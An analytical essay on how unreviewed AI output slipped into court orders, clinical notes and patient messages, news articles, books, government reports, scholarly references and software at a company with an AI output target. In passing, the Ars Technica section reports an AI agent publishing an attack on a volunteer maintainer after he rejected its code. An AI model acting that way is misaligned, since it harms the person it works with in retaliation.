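Judges' chambers have released unverified AI output too. In 2025, US District Judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order that staff had prepared with help from AI. FedScoop reports that the orders misquoted sources and referred to parties who were not in the cases.

In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case. This broke the law school's policy and Judge Neals's own, which he had given to staff only orally. In Judge Wingate's chambers, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the case file, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. Wingate's chambers had no rules on generative AI,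 The Washington Times (2025) reports. Both chambers issued opinions with errors, one despite an oral ban and the other without a policy, but two cases are too few to show that an oral ban has no effect.

Both chambers had a review process that might have caught the errors. Neither decision went through it, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). Neals's drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results his clerks had to verify, but staff put an early draft on the public docket before that review. Wingate gave a similar account of his order.

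Sullivan & Cromwell's review missed the errors, while the two judges say their chambers issued the orders without the usual review. Automation bias may explain why the intern and the clerk trusted the AI's output, but it does not explain how an unreviewed draft became a court order. The Washington Times reports that both judges signed the rulings, so a judge's signature did not guarantee that the usual checks had taken place.

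Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned both judges, said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that blaming an intern or a clerk "helps explain how it happened" but "ultimately doesn't matter". He is right about responsibility, but the explanation matters for preventing a repeat. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review process. The written ban addresses what the intern did, but an early draft can also contain errors unrelated to AI. Only a rule against docketing any draft before it is reviewed would address both.

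The parties found the errors in both orders. In New Jersey, defence lawyers wrote to Neals on July 22, 2025, just over three weeks after the opinion appeared. He removed the opinion from the public docket so that no one, including people representing themselves, would cite it in a later case.

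## Clinical notes, messages and claims: high volume and drafts that look finished

A medical note has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who checks a brief for errors. The clinician who signs the note may be the last person to compare it with what the patient said, and the next clinician to open the record will usually take it as fact. The number of notes and messages waiting puts more pressure on the signer than any single deadline does.

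### Why clinics buy drafting tools

Nearly 90% of US health systems have online portals where patients can message their clinicians. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians often answer these messages after working hours. Clinicians also have notes to write. Paul Lukac, UCLA Health's chief AI officer, says in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients.

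Some AI tools draft replies to these messages. Others, known as *ambient AI scribes*, record a consultation and turn it into a draft note. In both cases, a clinician is supposed to check the draft before it reaches the patient or the record.

Many clinicians welcome the help. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared clinicians before and after they got the tool, so early enthusiasm may explain part of the drop. Clinicians also became more likely to agree that they could fit in extra patients if urgently needed.

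Measured time savings from AI scribes are small. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those with AI scribes spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week, although most of the clinicians reported saving hours each week. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for any saving in documentation time as low-certainty.

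If a doctor sees 20 patients in a shift, a saving of 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient. That is net of the time the doctor already spends reading the drafts, so another 48 seconds of checking per note would use up the whole saving. A clinic that fills the saved minutes with extra appointments has no time left for that check.

A longer check might also undo some of the relief. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that the time saved in the larger study is unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. Part of the benefit may be that doctors no longer have to reconstruct each consultation from memory, which is roughly what a thorough check would require.

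### Faulty replies that physicians sent

Biro, Handley and colleagues tested this kind of checking in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

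Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least one in five edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a doctor checked the advice, since they may have only softened the tone.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Fifteen of the 20 agreed that the drafts were safe to use, although at least 14 of those 15 must have just sent a patient a reply with an error in it.

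Physicians could have caught two of the errors from the patient's message alone, because it contained the warning signs. A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to work out what might be wrong with the patient, while one who starts from a draft already has an explanation to agree with. Biro and colleagues also suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But all 20 physicians worked with AI drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have missed the same warning signs without them.

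Clinicians in real clinics have been much less willing to use the drafts. In three of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these pilots they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Biro and colleagues instructed their physicians to work from the draft, whereas a doctor in a clinic can ignore it. The pilots also used GPT-4, and some clinicians complained about its tone, relevance and accuracy. Clinicians will probably use better drafts more often, and the mammography experiment suggests that people may follow a tool's errors after seeing it do well.

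In a simulated oncology study in the same review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### How much editing a careful clinician would do

Physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves, according to Dartmouth's July 2026 press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The study behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much of a draft a clinician would want to change, but did not time anyone. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations from a hospital's patient portal, trained models on 144,000 of them, and built their tests from the remaining 2,000.

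An AI judge compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. The comparison produced a score:

score = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains. Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. Then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27.

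The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. In the example, the clinician would read ten sentences, delete eight and write three, instead of writing five. That could take longer, particularly if the clinician has to think through medical claims in some of the eight before rejecting them.

A good draft can get a low score. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians differ in what they think a patient needs to hear, and a busy one may be happy to send a good reply they would have written differently.

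More worryingly, models without special prompting or training asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

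An AI draft that answers a patient's message looks finished even when the clinician should ask the patient a question instead. To notice that the question is missing, the clinician has to do much of the work of writing a reply.

The evidence on whether drafts save time is mixed. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. One live trial in Hu and colleagues' review measured time and found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

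Careful editing could plausibly take longer than writing, but Dartmouth has not yet tested this by timing doctors. Where it does take longer, a doctor can save time only by accepting sentences that a more careful edit would have changed. Many of those sentences will have only harmless problems of style, but the doctor has to read closely to know which ones.

### What AI scribes get wrong

Doctors who use scribes do notice mistakes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group. DAX produced no clear saving. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so if the 23-second difference between Nabla and the control group came entirely from those visits,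 Nabla saved about 78 seconds per visit in which it was used.

Physicians in the trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often as missing information or wrong pronouns, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for errors without relying on the signing doctor. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of doctors with actors playing patients, some came from a US research collection, and the researchers wrote the rest. AI models compared each note with the transcript and proposed possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute the more important ones, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 177 notes (31.3%).

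| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| The clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | A definite aspirin allergy |
| A telephone call with no examination | Examination findings, including a description of a rash |
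| The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic had done the tracing that day |
| The clinician said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | Advice for the patient but no diagnosis |
| The clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew it | "Thumb spica applied" |

Most of these entries would look normal to someone reading only the note. The aspirin allergy appeared in the note from a consultation about chest pain, where it could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

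Unlike a lawyer checking a brief, a clinician signing a note was present for what it describes. A doctor who remembers a call knows, for example, that nobody examined the patient's rash. This memory is the main independent check on the note, but it fades as the doctor sees more patients. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that some clinicians do not recognise their own notes, or remember the patient, at the next visit. A doctor who signs all the day's notes in the evening will remember less to check them against than one who signs each note before seeing the next patient.

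AI checkers do not yet reliably catch omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, they could usually distinguish notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but they did little better than chance when something was missing.

### How far to trust the one-in-three figure

The share of faulty notes depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had one model judge the same proposed errors in a fifth of the notes under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could reasonably defend, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second.

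Two clinicians also checked samples without knowing which errors the panel had confirmed. One judged 20 of 21 confirmed errors genuine, and the other judged all 12 genuine. But they also judged genuine all 13 of the proposed errors that the panel had rejected. Either the strict count leaves out many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept flagged errors when asked to check a list of them. Fox and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which from their samples.

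Other features of the study raise the figure. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name or sex that a hospital system would have supplied. One note named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. The mix of consultations also affects the figure, since the rate was 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American ones.

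Fox and colleagues did not examine notes written by clinicians, which also contain errors. They cite a scribe company's own comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite a larger comparison in which 30 raters judged notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher on every measure of quality.

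If 31.3% of notes contain an error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about six with one. Physicians in Lukac and colleagues' trial said significant inaccuracies occurred occasionally, which may mean that notes in real clinics are better or that doctors miss many of the errors. Nobody has measured how many of the errors in the 565 notes a signing clinician would catch.

### Patients as the last check

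In Great Britain, regulators do not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Fox and colleagues explain that this exemption depends on the clinician's review, so a clinician who signs in a hurry weakens the main reason for it. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff must check notes and letters for accuracy before adding them to a patient's record.

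NHS England is also encouraging rapid adoption. In January 2026 it urged health providers to take up AI notetaking and published a list of 19 suppliers that had self-certified as meeting its core requirements, according to Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) that 27 scribes were in use in England by the end of August.

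Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 personal accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the output. Several of the accounts describe patients finding errors that staff had missed.

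One patient read in a summary that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". Another summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

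Patients can independently check a note because they remember the conversation too. Someone who has never taken Prozac will notice it in a letter. But a patient may not know what a test result should say, and one of those who spotted a wrong diagnosis was a healthcare professional. Patients also need to see the note and have some reason to question it. In the poll, nearly 90% of people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

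The accounts came from people who chose to respond, so they cannot show how often scribes make mistakes. They also leave out errors that neither the clinician nor the patient noticed. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. One respondent found a letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

### Errors and documented harm

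The public evidence documents many errors but little physical harm. Lukac and colleagues recorded one mild adverse event in a trial where physicians used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits. The wrong diagnosis in Healthwatch England's collection distressed the patient, who called it "a very traumatising experience", made worse when staff described the error as a typo. The experiments by Fox and colleagues and by Biro and colleagues involved no real patients, so they could reveal dangerous errors but not injuries.

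*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautions that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Harm from a note can also be hard to trace. If a scribe leaves out a drug allergy in March and another doctor prescribes that drug in October, investigators may examine only the prescription.

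A trial with only one mild event suggests that serious harm is not frequent. But the trial lasted only two months, so it would probably have missed harm from a wrong entry that matters only when the patient next falls ill.

### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

Health insurance offers an older example of how high volume can affect human review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. The system, which did not use generative AI, compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's (2023) summary of the findings.

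Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

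Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and a simple rule may handle most mismatches correctly. But nobody can find the exceptions in 1.2 seconds, especially without opening the patient's file.

PxDx let doctors approve denials without looking at any evidence that might have contradicted the system, so automation bias is probably not the main explanation. Cigna also had little financial reason to slow the doctors down. The denied tests typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal. The patient bore most of the loss from a wrong denial, and Cigna often would not learn of the mistake.

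Patients filed a proposed class action over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has required a licensed clinician, rather than an algorithm alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Doctors had already signed off on the PxDx denials, so a rule like this will change little unless doctors also read the patient's file.

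## News, books and reports: thin editing and outsourced work

Newspapers, publishers and consultancies pay people to improve the structure, argument and style of a text before the public sees it. These people often assume that whoever supplied the text has checked the facts. If an AI model invents a book title, quotation or reference that fits the surrounding text, the error can survive several rounds of careful editing.

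### A reading list of books that did not exist

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 titles. Ten of the books did not exist, although the list credited them to real novelists such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to produce the list for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. Buscaglia told 404 Media that he normally checked AI material but had not done so this time.

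The Sun-Times newsroom did not write or approve the supplement. A manager at the paper's owner told 404 Media that the newsroom did not usually review such sections because they came from another newspaper publisher. The manager said the company had wrongly assumed that publisher had an editorial process. Readers noticed the fake titles and posted about them online.

Automation bias may explain what Buscaglia did, but the newspaper trusted a supplier and did not know that AI was involved. A search for just three of the 15 titles, chosen at random, would have had a 98% chance of including at least one invented book.

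Newspapers have a reasonable case for not editing syndicated material, but only if they know that the supplier checks it. They buy it partly to save that work, and if every buyer checked the same list, they would duplicate each other's effort. One check at King Features would have protected all of them, including the Philadelphia Inquirer, which also ran the supplement.

### How a summary becomes a quotation

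In 2026, The New York Times attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader. *AI in journalism*, a list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he had not said (Tobitt, 2026).

This kind of error is hard to catch in editing because the summary may be accurate, so the remark will probably sound like Poilievre to an editor. Finding the mistake requires checking the words against a recording or transcript, and editors normally rely on whoever added the quotation marks to have done that.

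In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article over a similar mistake. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library, and an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article quoted sentences, supposedly from Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. Shambaugh pointed this out himself. The article's writer reported having worked on it while ill and rushed.

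Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, explained on social media that he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. An AI tool meant to extract quotations from the blog post had not worked. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and got paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He was hurrying to finish and did not check them against the post.

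Edwards gave this explanation after the error was public, so it deserves some of the caution that lawyers' excuses do. But it is more specific than most of those excuses, and he took the blame and cleared his co-author. His fever and hurry make his own lapse understandable, but they don't explain why nobody else caught it. The blog post was public, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a minute or two. A newsroom that relies on reporters alone to check quotations will sometimes publish errors they miss when they are ill.

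### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, was edited far more heavily than a news story. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum says that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. Five rounds of editing produced over 4,000 tracked changes, and some of the citations were challenged. The published book still contained 26 faulty quotations.

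Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, contacted Rosenbaum within days of publication. He asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also asked about a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, which she had never made.

During editing, people caught dead links, false identifiers and quotations with no source. "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived," Rosenbaum writes. If each of five rounds had an independent 50% chance of catching each fake quotation, only about 3% of them would get through. But the rounds are not independent if every reader looks for text that seems wrong, because a quotation that seems right to the first editor will probably seem right to the fifth.

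Lack of time does not convincingly explain this case. The book has more than 400 citations. Checking 400 at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, and Rosenbaum describes 15 months of editing. Book publishers usually leave the accuracy of quotations to the author, so the editors may never have thought of this checking as their job.

Rosenbaum accepts responsibility but also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. This explanation is convenient for him because it implies that his original research was sound, but it is plausible. It matters for anyone who uses AI to polish a text, because the edit can introduce errors into quotations that have already been checked.

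Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who studies AI in health care, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (Lin, 2026), an interview published in China. He knew that such tools invent references and checked all of his, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out to be a fake the chatbot had added. Only a check after the last AI edit would deal with this problem.

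### Reports written for governments

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that automatically penalises some welfare recipients. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written, on a subject outside her field. The Associated Press reported that Rudge found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

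Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Its reviewers should have checked the first version. The department could also have done so, but a client that pays for outside expertise has some reason to read the recommendations and leave checking the footnotes to the experts.

The department said that the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations. Rudge found the new references less reassuring, because a claim that stays exactly the same when its source is replaced with different ones probably never depended on the original. Invented references can therefore be a sign that someone wrote the argument first and looked for support afterwards.

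*A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes an embarrassment at KPMG similar to Deloitte's.

Governments have also published such errors. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or quasi-official documents. One of the best-known American examples is the Make America Healthy Again Commission's May 2025 report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up its references and found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The report credited one of them to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS that she had not written it. The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the references. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

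A presidential order in February gave the commission a 100-day deadline, and it published the report two days early. The timing is consistent with haste but, as with court filings, a nearby deadline is weak evidence that the deadline caused the errors. The same administration also set the deadline and published the report, so it could have allowed more time.

### What editors check and what they assume

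Editors check that a text is clear, its argument coherent and its tone right, while fact-checkers compare its claims with sources. Some magazines employ separate fact-checkers, but many organisations expect writers to check their own facts.

Relying on suppliers for facts used to make more sense for editors, because suppliers knew more about those facts and it was efficient to trust them. A reporter who quoted someone had usually heard or read the words, and a consultant who cited a book had usually at least seen it in a catalogue. A supplier who uses AI may never have seen the source, and the editor cannot tell this from the text.

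Good editing could slightly increase the proportion of invented quotations in a text. Editors cut quotations that ramble and keep those that make the point neatly. A quotation that a model has written to suit the argument is likely to be neat, so it may survive editing more often than a real one. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

In the cases where the person who noticed is known, they were outside the organisation and usually had a specific reason to doubt the text.

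| Publication | Who noticed | What made the error visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-Times supplement | Readers | The novelists had not written those books |
| Ars Technica article | The man it quoted | He knew what he had written |
| *The Future of Truth* | A newspaper reporter | He asked where a quotation came from |
| Deloitte report | A legal researcher | He knew the supposed author's field |
| US children's health report | Reporters | They looked up the studies |

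Three of these five errors came to light because someone knew a real person's work. Errors that involve no identifiable person, such as an invented statistic, have nobody to object to them. False quotations and references are therefore probably more common among the known cases than among all the errors organisations publish.

### Fake freelancers

Some editors have published AI-written work because someone deceived them. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, ran an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. Tobitt reports that the supposed writer did not seem suspicious until they submitted an invoice in a different name. Wired magazine had caught a purported freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way a year earlier.

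These cases involve AI output that nobody had checked properly, but they are poor evidence about automation bias. The editors thought they were dealing with a person, so they can't have been deferring to a machine. They had also failed to check who the writer was, which is different from checking whether the article was true. A video call before commissioning might have exposed Blanchard, but it would not have exposed Buscaglia, who was a real journalist using his own name.

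The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer, a real person, had used ChatGPT while editing them, which broke the site's policy. Breaking the policy does not by itself make anything in the articles false.

### Invented references in scholarly papers

At scholarly journals, other researchers usually review a paper before publication, but they mostly judge the methods and the argument, and few have time to look up every reference. In March 2026, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported on an article in a Springer Nature journal in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. A librarian had looked them up on a hunch. The author said she had submitted the references by mistake and that a brain injury had contributed to the mistake. She then sent Retraction Watch a second list, which had more nonexistent sources, and later a third with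 real ones.

Such papers are still uncommon, but their number has grown quickly. Fortune (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet*, led by Topaz, of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told Lin that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked.

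Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reported much higher numbers. They tried to match 111 million references to real publications. The references came from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journal review. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues attributed the increase above that level to AI, and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

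The two studies' rates of invented references in PubMed Central differ more than twentyfold once both are expressed per paper. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references in August 2025. Papers in their sample averaged about 51 references, so that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, according to Lin.

The methods probably explain much of the difference between the two totals. Topaz's team had to be confident that each reference it counted was fabricated, and he describes false alarms as the hardest technical problem, so the audit likely missed many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues did not have to judge individual references, but anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. Both found a steep rise from 2024, which is a more reliable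 finding than either total.

Review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The highest-impact journals removed a larger share and the lowest-impact journals a smaller one, but the share did not rise steadily in between.

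Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. This suggests that ordinary authors are accepting some AI suggestions without looking them up, and that entirely fabricated papers are a small part of the problem. A spot check is also much less likely to catch a fake in these papers than it would have been in the Sun-Times list. If two of 50 references are fake, checking three at random has only about a 12% chance of finding one.

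Researchers sometimes discover fake citations because they are named as the authors. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to his work that resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but listed the journal as *Nature* and had an identifier that led elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) recounts that Sarah Richardson learned of a false citation to her work only because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her about it.

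The number of invented references in a single field can be small enough to check by hand. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Arnold, Camp and colleagues confirmed three in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 appeared in seven publications, so one or two careless authors could change the total considerably.

### Whether invented references are disappearing

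The newest models may be ending the problem of fake citations. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on November 2, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other current models still invented them. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models invent none or almost none. By the end of the month, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

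A September 2026 study looks much less encouraging. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. The models fabricated 55.4% of their answers overall, and the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3%.

The tasks were very different. A model writing a literature review can choose papers it knows well, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one sentence, without web search. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted well. Models could decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so about half the time, but most of the others almost never did. The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026, while Queen and Zou tested models released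 up to September.

Both results can therefore be right. Someone who asks a current leading model for an overview of a topic will probably get real references. Asking for a citation to add to a sentence already written is riskier, and closer to the test that Topaz and colleagues set.

The published literature will take longer to improve than the models. Topaz told Lin that biomedical papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so those published in November 2026 were mostly submitted in the spring and summer. Many authors also use older or cheaper models. The *Lancet* audit stops in early 2026, when the rate was still rising, so it would not show any later fall.

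Citations that get a real paper's details wrong may also go uncorrected for longer than citations of invented papers. When the models in the September study named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the full author list only 51.7% of the time. They typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. An editor who recognised the title, journal and first author would have little reason to check the other names.

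Zhao and colleagues believe that another error, citing a real paper that does not support the claim, is more common and harder to detect. They expect such problems to be worse in journalism and government reports, which have no equivalent of a citation index where an editor could look up a factual claim.

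## Software: output targets and the limits of code review

Software companies have more ways to catch and correct errors than newsrooms do. They can run the code to see whether it works, and if it fails after release, they can often restore the previous version. The systems that store code also log who wrote and reviewed each change, and when. Researchers have used these logs to study what happened to code review at a company that set out to double its output with AI.

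### How code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual steps for releasing software. A developer works on a separate branch of the code and saves related edits together as a *commit*. When the work is ready, the developer opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the change. They can request modifications or approve it. Someone then merges the approved change into the main version, which developers later package and release to users.

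Most companies add automatic safeguards. Tests run the code on inputs with known correct results, often before anyone can merge it. In a gradual release, a small share of users get the new version first. If it fails, engineers *revert* the change, which restores the previous code.

When AI greatly increases the amount of code a company writes, the company can buy more computers to run the tests, but it can't add experienced reviewers as quickly. Gradual releases don't get much faster either, because engineers still have to wait for users to run into problems.

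### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

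The target alone seems to have had little effect on output. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used AI more. The study by He and colleagues also found little sign that people were gaming the measure. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter.

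The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
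| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, so reviewers as a group were doing more careful reviewing, but not nearly enough to keep up. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since a simple change may need no comment.

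Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have found the code harder to follow or been too busy to return to it.

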